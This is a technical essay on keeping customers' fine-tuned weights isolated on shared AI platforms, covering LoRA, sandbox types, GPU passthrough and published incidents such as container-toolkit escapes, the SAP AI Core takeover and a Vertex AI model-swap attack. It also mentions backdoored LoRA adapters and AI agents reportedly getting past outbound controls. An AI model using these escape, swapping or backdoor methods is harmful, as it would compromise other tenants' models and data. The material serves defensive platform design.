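# Isolating tenants on shared AI fine-tuning and serving platforms: what sandboxes leave uncovered

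## How tenants share models, and what a sandbox is

Companies that sell access to large language models often let customers fine-tune them. A customer supplies examples, the platform adjusts a pretrained model to fit them, and the customer then sends requests to the adjusted version. Many customers share the same machines, and often a single copy of the pretrained model. Platforms keep these customers, or tenants, apart largely with sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach on the computer running it. But each tenant needs assurance that the platform answers its requests with the weights its own fine-tuning job produced, and that no other tenant can learn anything about its data or what the model does with it. A platform could confine every program perfectly and still fail to meet either requirement, because some programs handle several tenants' weights at once inside the same sandbox.

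### One customer's path through the platform

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort claim letters. It uploads a few thousand letters with the correct labels, and the platform writes them to storage. It then submits a fine-tuning job, naming the pretrained model to start from (the base model) and settings such as the learning rate. Commonly, a scheduler then dispatches the task, sets up an instance consisting of hardware and a copy of the base model, and launches the training program (Xue, Pan and colleagues, *MuxTune*, 2026). When the job ends, the program saves the new weights to a file in storage. Later the serving engine, the program that holds models in GPU memory and answers requests, loads that file, and the insurer starts sending new claim letters as requests.

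Of these steps, only the training job naturally belongs to one tenant. A sandbox around the insurer's training job doesn't cover the serving engine or the control plane, which all tenants share. The control plane is the set of services that schedule jobs, hold the storage credentials and move files. For serving, Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Foundation Models* describes one shared deployment of a model to which the platform adds a particular customer's extra weights at runtime. Serving engines also keep a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text they have already processed. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) names leakage of prompts between tenants as a risk of sharing this cache.

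Even for the training job, the sandbox's importance depends on whose code runs there. Some platforms rent out machines and run the tenant's own training script. Xue and colleagues describe such infrastructure providers as only allocating hardware and running scripts. Sandboxes are designed to confine this kind of untrusted code. A fine-tuning API accepts only data and settings. The provider defines the model and runs its own training program, so there is no tenant code to confine. A malicious tenant would have to attack through its data files, unusual settings or the pattern of its requests. The risk then lies in the provider's own software, which the provider has good financial reasons to share among tenants.

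Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, falls between these two designs. According to Thinking Machines, the customer writes the training loop in a Python script that runs on the customer's own CPU and calls the platform for heavy operations, such as computing gradients or saving the model's state. But Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* compares the pool of machines behind those calls to one large training run, time-shared between models "often from different users". A container would have little to confine here, because the customer's script runs outside the platform and customers share the training run itself.

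### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn input into output. Most of them are stored in large matrices. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, so each tenant ends up with a private model as large as the original.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into two thin matrices. Let $W$ be a pretrained matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA trains a matrix $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The tenant's matrix is then

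$$W' = W + BA$$

For an input $x$, the layer computes $Wx + BAx$, with the second term scaled by a constant. $B$ starts at zero, so the tenant begins with exactly the base model. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ frozen. All the $A$ and $B$ matrices one tenant trains make up its adapter.

Adapters are appealing because they are small. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% of the original number. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes about 0.26 MB and the matrix 34 MB. Using a lower rank or adapting only some of the matrices shrinks the total further. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB. At that size, a hundred customised versions would take about 354 GB, including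 the base model, instead of 35 TB.

The same arithmetic applies to GPU memory, which costs far more than disk. Xue and colleagues measured a LoRA job on LLaMA-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and found that the frozen base took 13.4 of the 18.1 GB in use. Four GPUs with 48 GB each could hold only eight such jobs when every job brought its own copy, and nearly three quarters of the occupied memory would then hold eight identical copies of the base. Many tenants also use the same few base models. Xue and colleagues contrast thousands of developers with the seven base models available at OpenAI and three for Google's Gemini. Giving each tenant a separate copy of the base therefore sacrifices much of what made LoRA attractive.

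A platform can merge a finished adapter into the base model by computing $W + BA$ once and storing the result over $W$, which adds no delay when requests come in. To switch tenants, it subtracts $BA$ and adds the next tenant's product. Alternatively, it can leave $W$ unchanged and add $BAx$ separately for each request, so that requests for different adapters can share a batch. Hu and colleagues suggested this for cases where latency is not critical. Merging on a shared copy rewrites the base model in memory, so a skipped or faulty subtraction leaves one tenant's changes in the weights used for the next tenant. The separate method keeps the base model intact, but isolation still depends on the serving engine pairing every request with the right adapter.

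### What a sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can reach. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine. Programs request files, memory and network connections from it through system calls. *SideKernel*, by Prasakis (2026), sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in a shared kernel, in a programming language's runtime, or between separate kernels. Language runtimes are poorly suited to training because training code relies on compiled GPU libraries. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparative study, treats the four remaining options as a spectrum along which more work moves out of the host kernel.

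An ordinary process has the weakest boundary. The kernel gives each process its own memory and checks every file access against the permissions of the user account running the process. Two tenants' jobs that run as ordinary processes still share the kernel, the file system, the network and the list of running programs. An attacker needs only careless file permissions or one kernel bug to cross the boundary. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw. To exploit it, a program opened a particular file or used a debugging call, raced several threads against each other, and gained control of a page of memory that belonged to the system.

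A container is a process or group of processes under tighter limits from the same kernel. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) list its parts in *Firecracker*. Namespaces give the container a private view of users, processes and network interfaces, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and chroot gives it its own file tree. A filter named seccomp-bpf, which they consider the most important of these for security, restricts its system calls. Stricter filters break more software; the team cites a count of 224 different system calls for a typical Ubuntu installation. Containers still share the host kernel and the container runtime, which often runs as a privileged user, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*. An attacker needs one exploitable bug in the remaining system calls or in the software that sets up the container. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025)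 covers three such bugs in runc, a program that starts containers. All three let an attacker bypass runc's limits on writing to sensitive kernel files.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and reimplements the Linux system calls in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. When a confined program asks for its process ID, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host kernel never sees the request. For work that does need the host, the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list, and a helper process supplies files. The sandbox still shares the host kernel and processor, plus any files that the operator has mapped in. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and the host kernel together, and the two have no code in common.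 A GPU complicates the claim. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains that it relays driver operations to the drivers in the host kernel, so the GPU driver stays shared.

A micro-VM gives the workload its own real kernel inside a small virtual machine, which the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates. Amazon Web Services built Firecracker to run micro-VMs and uses it for its Lambda service. Agache and colleagues report a boot time under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB of extra memory per machine. The design treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so a tenant gains little by taking it over. Guest and host still share the processor, KVM (the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines) and the monitor, a host program that emulates devices for the guest. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million in the older, general-purpose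 QEMU. To break out, an attacker must get through the monitor or KVM. A further sandbox limits an attacker who takes over the monitor to 24 system calls and 30 device-control calls. The small size is a drawback for AI work, because the developers removed the GPU driver from the code they started with.

None of these boundaries stops side channels, by which one program infers another's secrets from effects on shared hardware, such as processor cache timing. Agache and colleagues rely on host settings for that, such as disabling the feature that lets two threads share a processor core. On a shared AI platform, a more important limit is that an attacker who takes over a program inside a sandbox gets everything that sandbox can reach. The gVisor project therefore advises running different customers' workloads in different sandboxes, which is impossible when a serving engine holds forty tenants'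 adapters in one process.

### Contamination and observation

Weight contamination is any change to the weights a tenant is served, in storage or in memory, that the tenant did not authorise and that comes from another tenant's activity. It can be accidental, as when a job with a mistyped path overwrites the insurer's adapter file or a faulty merge in the serving engine alters the insurer's weights. Observation means learning something about another tenant's data, weights or computation without permission, whether by reading a leftover training file or by inferring a prompt from response times. The two need different controls. For example, mounting a shared directory read-only prevents contamination through that directory but does not prevent observation. A neighbour that only slows down the insurer's job causes a third kind of problem, poor performance, which Agache and colleagues also treat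 separately from security.

A provider might also knowingly train one model on data pooled from many customers and serve it to all of them. Each customer's answers would then reflect the others' data, but no boundary would have failed, and the remedy would be contracts and data policy. In its white paper on adaptation, Google Cloud says it will not use customer data to improve its foundation models without permission, and *Data governance and generative AI* describes the models behind its Vertex AI Search as frozen. These promises about the provider's own conduct are useful, but they don't cover whether another tenant's job can write to the insurer's adapter file, so anyone assessing a platform should ask about that separately.

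Suppose a tenant uploads poisoned data, with examples designed to plant a hidden behaviour. In a pooled model, that behaviour could reach every customer. With LoRA on a frozen base, training changes only that tenant's $A$ and $B$. Because $W$ stays the same, so does every other tenant's $W'$, and the poisoning affects only the attacker's own adapter.

This holds only while the base stays frozen. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* says that adapter training often keeps the original parameters frozen, so a tenant should check whether this is true of its own training. Software that trains several tenants' adapters together must also keep the gradients from each tenant's data away from the other adapters. Freezing means that the training algorithm doesn't update $W$, but it doesn't guarantee that the memory is write-protected. A bug, a bad merge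 or a hostile program with write access can still alter $W$. Unlike an error in one tenant's $B$, an error in a shared $W$ affects every tenant using that copy.

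## Choosing a sandbox for training jobs, and where its protection ends

A tenant's weights can change or leak in three ways even when every sandbox works as designed. The weights may be outside the sandbox, for example in storage that another tenant's job can reach through interfaces the platform permits. Two sandboxes may share hardware, so that a program in one can affect or observe the other through the GPU or the processor. Or a single program may do work for several tenants, with no sandbox boundary between them.

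Sandboxes also have bugs, and the choice between a container, gVisor and a micro-VM largely determines how many an attacker must exploit to escape. That choice is harder for training than for ordinary web services, because a job that uses a GPU needs access through the sandbox boundary to a device driver, which normally runs in the host kernel.

### Shared resources outside the boundary

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. He assumed that access control already worked, so the program could read only what the customer had granted. The program could still leak that data by writing it to a permanent file in its owner's directory or to a temporary file that the owner checks from time to time, by sending the owner a message through the operating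 system, or by encoding a few bits in the bill.

In his most surprising example, the confined program needs only permission to read a file. Suppose the system prevents a program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading. The confined program opens the file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The program's owner then tries to open the same file for writing, and the attempt fails if the bit is a one. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep the programs in step, the confined program can send its owner a stream of bits using only calls the system permits.

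Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never intended to carry information. A program can use a covert channel by varying its load on the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close all these channels, but he considered this impractical because even reading from disk requires calling the operating system. His workable rule was that any program a confined program calls must either be trusted by the customer or be confined as well.

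A fine-tuning job has to read training data and save an adapter, so it calls a storage service. It probably also sends logs to a logging service and fetches a container image from a registry. Under Lampson's rule, the platform must either trust each of those services to keep tenants apart or run a separate, confined copy for each tenant. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but the same reasoning applies to weight contamination. If one tenant's job can write to a file that the serving engine later loads for another tenant, it can change the other tenant's model through that file, just as it could leak secrets through it.

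He also noticed that a faulty program leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves none. If a contaminated adapter made the insurer's model produce nonsense, the insurer would notice. But a small change could go unnoticed for a long time, because a fine-tuned model has no single correct answer to check each output against.

Some of these channels are much harder to close than others. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry if removing it is impractical. A timing channel can reveal information about an adapter but cannot change it. Contamination requires write access to something, and storage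 permissions are among the easier protections to get right, which helps a platform that has to set priorities.

A platform can mount only the insurer's directory in a job's sandbox and block all other traffic. But the control plane determines which directory belongs to which tenant, and if that mapping is wrong, the job can reach another tenant's files. One could call this a badly configured sandbox, but switching to a stronger one, such as a micro-VM, won't correct the mapping, because the micro-VM will enforce whatever mount it is given.

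### Shared hardware and shared programs

If two tenants' jobs use the same GPU, either at the same time or one after the other, their separation depends on how the hardware and its driver manage memory, including whether anything clears the data the earlier job left behind. This is true even if each job runs in its own container.

In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) set up three AI agents on one machine, each in its own gVisor sandbox. All three sent their requests to one inference server, Ollama, which ran in another gVisor sandbox with access to the GPUs. The agents had one owner, so sharing the server was not a problem. If they had belonged to three competing companies, the sandbox around the server would have protected the host from a fault in Ollama, but it would not have kept the companies' requests separate inside the server. The same limit applies to a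 sandbox around a program that trains several tenants' adapters together.

### One adapter from the job to the answer

The table below follows the insurer's adapter through a platform where the insurer's training job runs in its own sandbox and the shared serving engine runs in another.

| Where the adapter is | Who or what can write to it | Which sandbox intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | The insurer's own job; anyone who controls the host; another tenant's job, if both share a GPU and its separation fails | All types keep other jobs out, and a micro-VM does so most strongly. None helps if one program trains several tenants' adapters |
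| File in storage | Any job, service or person with write credentials, or with network access to a share that asks for none | None protects the file itself. Mounts and network rules limit what a confined job can reach |
| Loader, the part of the serving engine that reads the file | Anyone who can change the file, the record of which file belongs to the insurer, or the loader's own code | None checks that the file is the right one. Any type can limit the damage if a malicious file takes over the loader |
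| GPU memory | The serving engine; the GPU driver; another program on the same GPU, if its separation fails | A micro-VM with a whole GPU keeps other programs off it. Containers and gVisor rely on the host's driver. None separates adapters inside the engine |
| Answer | The serving engine, which chooses the adapter for each request and could choose the wrong one | None |

Most entries in the right-hand column are blank or conditional. For example, if someone swaps a file in storage, the loader loads it into GPU memory without any program crossing a sandbox boundary.

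*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that, when a sandbox is used to evaluate an AI system, a claim about the deployed system can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. This rule transfers well to tenant isolation. A provider that says its customers' weights are isolated needs evidence for all five rows, and an excellent micro-VM supports only the first row and part of the fourth.

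### How each sandbox gives a job its GPU

An NVIDIA driver has two parts. One runs inside a kernel with full privileges, and the other is a set of libraries that the training program loads. The program controls the GPU with ioctl calls, system calls that carry commands for a particular device. According to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), most of the data instead moves through memory that the driver maps into the program. Sandboxes for GPU jobs differ mainly in whose kernel runs the privileged part of the driver.

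In an ordinary container, a training job uses the host's GPU driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of helper programs on the host, sets up the container to communicate with the driver and the GPU. The job's commands then go directly to the host's driver, where a bug can give the tenant control of the host. Such bugs are routine; according to the 2023 gVisor proposal, NVIDIA published driver vulnerabilities in moderately large batches every three or four months.

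gVisor leaves the driver in the host kernel but filters what reaches it. When a job issues a GPU command, the Sentry, gVisor's substitute kernel, copies the parameters into its own memory, translates any pointers and file handles, and repeats the call to the host driver. It forwards only the commands on a fixed list, which the developers compiled by running a large number of GPU workloads. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes the effect on speed as negligible. It adds that the rest of gVisor's protection for the host remains, so a bug in the Linux file system or network code is still out of the job's direct reach. The project handles TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in much the same way, as gVisor's *TPU Support* explains.

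If the driver mishandles a command that gVisor forwards, a job can exploit the bug through gVisor. gVisor also doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes on its own. The 2023 proposal listed better isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal and left it to the driver, which by default stops one program from using GPU objects that another created. Two tenants who share a GPU under gVisor therefore depend on the same driver code as two tenants in plain containers. gVisor's guidance is to install driver updates promptly, but its proxy works only with particular driver versions, so an operator may have to wait for a gVisor release before applying an urgent fix from NVIDIA.

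A micro-VM can move the GPU driver out of the host. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in a light virtual machine. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes, the usual software for managing clusters, starts together. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* requires a host with no NVIDIA driver loaded. The Linux feature VFIO assigns the physical GPU directly to the virtual machine, using an IOMMU, hardware that limits which host memory a device can access. According to Kata Containers, the runtime attaches the GPU as the virtual machine starts, and a small program inside then finds it and loads NVIDIA's driver into the guest kernel. A tenant who exploits that driver gains control of a kernel that only its own job uses.

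This arrangement limits how a machine's GPUs can be used. NVIDIA supports it only if all the passed-through GPUs on a machine go to one virtual machine, and doesn't support using it with vGPU, NVIDIA's software for splitting a GPU between virtual machines. A machine set up for Kata can't run ordinary GPU containers at the same time. The limits may vary with the configuration, since Kata Containers lists one GPU per pod among the supported modes for machines with encrypted memory. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes a similar experimental feature for Docker's own sandboxes, which requires a GPU that nothing else is using.

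Micro-VMs also lose some of their advantages when they run GPU jobs. Firecracker has no GPU support, so NVIDIA's version of Kata uses QEMU, which is much larger. The guest kernel also controls the GPU directly, with no host driver in between, so it matters more that the platform resets the device properly before the next tenant gets it. I still expect a bug in the few devices QEMU is emulating to be harder to find than one in a GPU driver that every job uses constantly, but nobody seems to have measured this.

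A one-tenant node, a whole machine reserved for one customer, works with any of these sandboxes. Even if a tenant escapes from a plain container, there is no other customer's job on the host to reach. But the tenant will find whatever credentials the machine uses to connect to the control plane, so the platform still has a reason to confine the job.

### The 2025 container toolkit escape

The helper programs that attach a GPU can also let a tenant escape the sandbox. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published details of CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a hook, a small program that the toolkit runs on the host as the container starts. The hook ran with high privileges but took some of its environment settings from the container image, which the tenant had written. A malicious image could use those settings to make the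 hook load the tenant's code.

The result was full control of the host as its root user. On a shared machine, this would have let one customer read or alter the data and models of every other customer there. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible consequences and records a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The flaw does not appear to have caused known harm at the time. The public record kept by MITRE (2025) includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated the day after Wiz's article, that lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total".

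Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who could not upgrade at once could disable the hook. Wiz had reported a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, and it advises platforms never to rely on containers alone but to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells security products and has an interest in alarming people, but its advice follows from how the escape worked. The vulnerable program ran on the host before the tenant's program started, so no restriction on the running job's system calls would have prevented it.

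gVisor does not necessarily take this helper out of the picture, because operators can use NVIDIA's toolkit to start gVisor containers as well. Perot and Chen install it on the host for their demonstration, in a later, fixed version. In the Kata arrangement, NVIDIA lists the toolkit among the components for ordinary container machines and leaves it off the list for Kata machines. The equivalent set-up work takes place inside the virtual machine, where a similar bug would expose only the tenant who exploited it.

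The toolkit escape doesn't fit any of the three situations above. The boundary itself failed. Better sandboxes are supposed to prevent such failures, and a micro-VM probably would have prevented this one.

### What happened in SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core is a service where customers of the software company SAP train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the company's researchers, using a customer account with basic permissions, gained control of the whole service through an ordinary training job. They submitted a workflow file, and the platform started a pod and ran their code in it. They needed no exploit to get this far, because the service is meant to run customers' code.

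A proxy in another container of the same pod blocked most of the pod's network access, and SAP's configuration checks rejected dangerous options such as running as root. But the checks missed two settings. One let the job see the proxy container's processes, which exposed an access token for the central server that configures the cluster's proxies. The other let the job run under the proxy's user ID. Because the traffic rules exempted the proxy from its own restrictions, the researchers' code was also exempt and could scan the internal network.

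What they found there had very little protection:

- A logging service returned its full configuration on request, including cloud credentials. These opened a large store of logs from SAP's services and from customers' pods. SAP says the logs from its services were not sensitive.
- Six file shares accepted anyone who could reach them over the network. They held code and training datasets, in folders sorted by customer ID, and a visitor could edit the files as well as read them.
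- An installation server called Tiller, part of an old version of the Helm package manager, took commands without asking for a password. Reading from it revealed credentials for SAP's internal container images and build files, with permission to change both.

Tiller also accepted instructions to install software. The researchers gave it a package that started a new pod with cluster-administrator rights, which gave them full control of the cluster. An attacker could have entered other customers' pods, stolen their models and datasets, and tampered with their training data or their models' answers. The researchers could also read, in plain text, the passwords and keys that customers had stored to let SAP AI Core access their accounts on other services, such as Amazon Web Services. Another key gave write access to SAP's images on Google's container registry, so an attacker could have altered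 software that SAP would later run.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one and replaced the affected credentials by 16 February, but on 28 February Wiz bypassed the patch using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May, and Wiz published its account in July. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

The researchers never attacked the host kernel, so a micro-VM's separate guest kernel would not have stopped them directly. Kata puts a whole pod into one virtual machine. If SAP had simply switched to Kata, the proxy would have moved into the virtual machine along with the job, and the two permissive settings could have worked much as before. A micro-VM would have stopped the attack at this step, near its start, only if SAP had also moved the traffic rules out to the host, where changing the user ID inside the guest has no effect.

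After that point, a micro-VM would not have blocked any step of the attack. The logging service, the file shares and Tiller all responded to ordinary network requests, and a request from a virtual machine looks much like one from a container. Micro-VMs around the other customers' jobs would have helped little against someone with administrator rights, who can read stored secrets through the cluster's own interface and change what runs on it. In Lampson's terms, the job could call programs that were neither confined nor trustworthy, because their designers had assumed that nobody hostile could reach the internal network. Wiz thinks requiring authentication on those services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

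Prasakis treats a sandbox's connection to its host and its connections to other machines as two separate boundaries to defend. Stronger kernels and smaller monitors improve the boundary with the host. The attack on SAP AI Core used only connections to other machines, so defending against it requires network rules that the tenant's code cannot alter and services that check who is calling. Prasakis notes that OpenAI's agents also got past outbound controls, through a chain of vulnerabilities, when they broke into Hugging Face.

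A single successful attack does not show how common such weaknesses are, especially because security companies publish the attacks that work. But SAP AI Core was the third AI platform in Wiz's series, after Hugging Face and Replicate, and the individual mistakes were ordinary enough that other platforms could plausibly have made them too. Default settings that require no password are a familiar problem in clusters that were built for internal use and later opened to outside customers.

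### A dedicated node with a micro-VM

One simple option is for the platform to give every training job its own machine, run the job there in a micro-VM, and destroy the VM when the job ends. No other tenant then shares the host kernel, the driver, the processor caches or the GPU memory while the job runs. A tenant that exploits the GPU driver gains control of only its own guest kernel, and even a full escape reaches a host with no other tenants on it. Joint training cannot arise, because each program works for one tenant.

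I think this reply is largely right about training. A dedicated machine removes the shared program and nearly all of the shared hardware, and it is the best design available for tenants who bring their own code. The machine will still go to another customer next, so the platform has to clear the GPU's memory and make sure that the previous tenant left nothing behind in firmware. That is much less work than keeping two hostile jobs apart on one GPU.

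Reserving a whole machine is expensive for small jobs. One LoRA job like the one Xue and colleagues measured would leave more than 90% of the GPU memory idle on a machine with four 48 GB GPUs. A customer fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight model on a few thousand letters would pay mostly for unused capacity. Large customers with long runs may fill a machine and hardly notice the difference in cost.

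More importantly, the design protects the adapter only until the job saves it. The insurer's file then goes to a storage service that also holds other tenants' files, and a serving engine later loads it alongside other customers' adapters. The control plane still has credentials for every tenant, and the registry still supplies the images that every job starts from. The SAP attack would also have worked on dedicated machines if they were in the same cluster and could reach the same internal services.

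The provider could also give each tenant its own serving machine. This would protect the GPU memory and the answers, but it would require a separate copy of the base model for every tenant. Storage, the registry and the control plane would still be shared, and separating those too would mean building each tenant a private platform.

If tenants supply scripts or container images, it is still worth paying for a micro-VM with whole GPUs, no GPU driver on the host, and network rules enforced outside the virtual machine. gVisor is a reasonable second choice where whole-machine allocation is too expensive, if the operator updates drivers quickly and never runs two tenants' code on the same GPU. Plain containers are defensible for the provider's own training program, or on a single-tenant node whose credentials would be of little use to an attacker.

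For a fine-tuning API that accepts only data and settings, I would put less effort into the sandbox and more into limiting the job's permissions. A job with a credential for the whole storage bucket can overwrite every adapter on the platform without escaping its micro-VM. Limiting the job to reading one tenant's dataset and writing one new adapter file leaves an attacker little to gain, whichever sandbox it runs in.

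## Protecting weights between training and loading

An adapter is stored as a file most of the time. After the insurer's training job ends and before a serving engine loads the file, other services may register, copy or convert it. During that time, an attacker can replace or copy the file without breaching any sandbox.

### The Vertex AI upload flaw

*Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such an attack on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training and serving models. Customers upload models with a Python library, which copies the model's files to a bucket (a named container in cloud storage) and then registers the model. A service agent, an account that Google's software uses, reads the files from the bucket and loads them into the serving infrastructure.

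If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the library built a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first. The library would then upload the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

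The attacker gave every authenticated Google Cloud account access to the bucket and set up a small program that ran whenever a file arrived. In the proof of concept, the whole exchange took less than 2.5 seconds.

| Time after upload | Event | File that a digest taken now would identify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The customer's library uploads a 601-byte model file | The customer's |
| 804 ms | The attacker's program detects the file | The customer's |
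| 1,433 ms | The program replaces it with a 2,945-byte file that carries malicious code | The attacker's |
| 2,460 ms | Google's service agent reads the file | The attacker's |

When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran inside Google's serving container. The file had arrived by the normal route, so no sandbox had failed.

The attack worked only if the project had no default bucket in that region yet and the customer relied on the default name. A new customer following the standard instructions could easily meet both conditions. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 saw no exploitation outside its own tests.

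### A trusted service acting for the wrong party

This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone misleads a trusted service into using its authority on their behalf. The attacker had no permission to put anything in the customer's serving container, but Google's service agent did, and it loaded whatever file was at the registered address. The customer's library was also a confused deputy, because it used the customer's credentials to deliver the model to the attacker.

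The attacker owned the bucket and had opened it to everyone, so every access check correctly allowed the customer to write to it and the service agent to read from it. Tighter permissions on the customer's own buckets would not have helped, because the model was never stored there. The platform needed to verify either who owned the bucket or that the file's contents were what the customer had sent.

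The attacker's program also downloaded the original file before overwriting it, so the attack involved observation as well as contamination. Checking the file's contents at loading time would have stopped the malicious file from running, but the attacker would still have had a copy of the customer's model. Checking ownership before the upload would have prevented both.

### When to compute the digest

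A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte gives a different digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. If the customer's library had computed the digest of the 601-byte file before uploading it and sent that digest to the registry over the customer's own authenticated connection, the loader would have found that the 2,945-byte file it received had a different digest and would have refused to load it.

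If the registry had instead computed the digest itself at any time after 1,433 ms, it would have recorded the digest of the attacker's file as genuine, and every later check of that file would have passed. Keeping the customer's digest in the same bucket as the model is no better, because anyone who can replace the model can also replace the digest.

The loader also has to hash the same bytes it loads. If it hashes the file in storage and then reads it again, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) identifies a similar gap between check and use when a CPU verifies a model and then sends it to the GPU. A simple defence against a swap in storage is to read the file once into memory that no other tenant can write to, hash that copy and load from it.

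With a fine-tuning API, the insurer never holds the adapter before it reaches storage. The training program has it first, so that program should compute the digest as it saves the weights and report the digest directly to the control plane. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, similarly recommends signing a model as early as possible, because a compromised insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

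### Pickle, safetensors and valid but wrong weights

The swapped file could run code because of its format. Python programs often save models with pickle, a built-in module that turns objects into files and back. A pickle file can specify a function for Python to call while it rebuilds an object, and that function can be any the attacker chooses. The Vertex AI demonstration used joblib, a library that wraps pickle, and the malicious code ran before the serving container could check what kind of object it had loaded.

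The safetensors format avoids the danger of pickle files, which can run code when loaded. A safetensors file holds the weights as plain arrays of numbers, with a header giving their names, shapes and types, so loading it means copying numbers into memory. A platform that serves only adapters has little reason to accept anything else. It should refuse pickle files, because preferring safetensors may still leave the pickle version available. *PickleBall* (2025), which includes a study of the model hub Hugging Face, found that publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. Repositories containing both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month.

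Safetensors would have stopped the attacker's code in the Vertex AI case, but not the swap. Another adapter of the same rank for the same base model has matrices of the same shapes, so the loader can read it without error, and the insurer's requests would get answers from someone else's weights.

A careful attacker can make the substitute hard to notice. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes how to alter someone else's published adapter so that it keeps the same architecture and performs normally on its task, but misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The attacker needs the adapter, its configuration and some knowledge of the task, but not the training data. Preparing such a file would probably take longer than the two seconds available in the Vertex AI attack, but an attacker could copy the model during one upload and have the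 altered version ready for the next.

### What a serving account can read

The malicious code in the 2026 demonstration stole an access token for the account that ran the serving container. The container was in what Google calls a tenant project, which Google owns and uses to host a customer's workloads. In its test environment, Unit 42 used the token to find and read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with trained weights.

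The study doesn't report that any of those deployments belonged to another customer. The attack crossed between customers when someone in one project got a file loaded into another customer's serving container. The token's read access after that is a separate finding, which shows that the account had more access than its own deployment needed.

Two years earlier, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) had found similarly broad permissions on Vertex AI. One flaw was that training jobs running the customer's own code used a service agent that could create, read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and read all its tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An employee allowed only to start training jobs could take the agent's credentials from inside a job and reach all of this data.

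The other flaw affected serving. The researchers deployed a model whose container image gave them a remote shell, which let them run commands inside the container. The account they obtained had read-only access, which was enough to download the images of every model deployed from the project. It could also list and copy storage buckets, where they found the adapter files of fine-tuned language models. The customer couldn't download these files because Google's web console had disabled the export button for those models.

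The models copied in ModeLeak all came from the researchers' own test project. Some belonged to other teams working in that project, but none belonged to another customer. Unit 42 says Google has since fixed both flaws. However, the serving account in the 2026 study had the same name, `custom-online-prediction`, and could again read other deployments' files. Google may have closed the routes found in 2024 without narrowing the account's general access to storage. On a platform where one such account serves several customers, the same permissions would expose all their adapters.

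### Separate identities and encryption keys

The first control is therefore to give each tenant's jobs and deployments their own accounts. The tight limits on a training job's permissions should extend to serving, so that the insurer's deployment can read only the insurer's adapter. An attacker who stole either account's token would then gain very little. The main drawback is administrative, because a platform with thousands of customers has to create, limit and delete thousands of accounts automatically.

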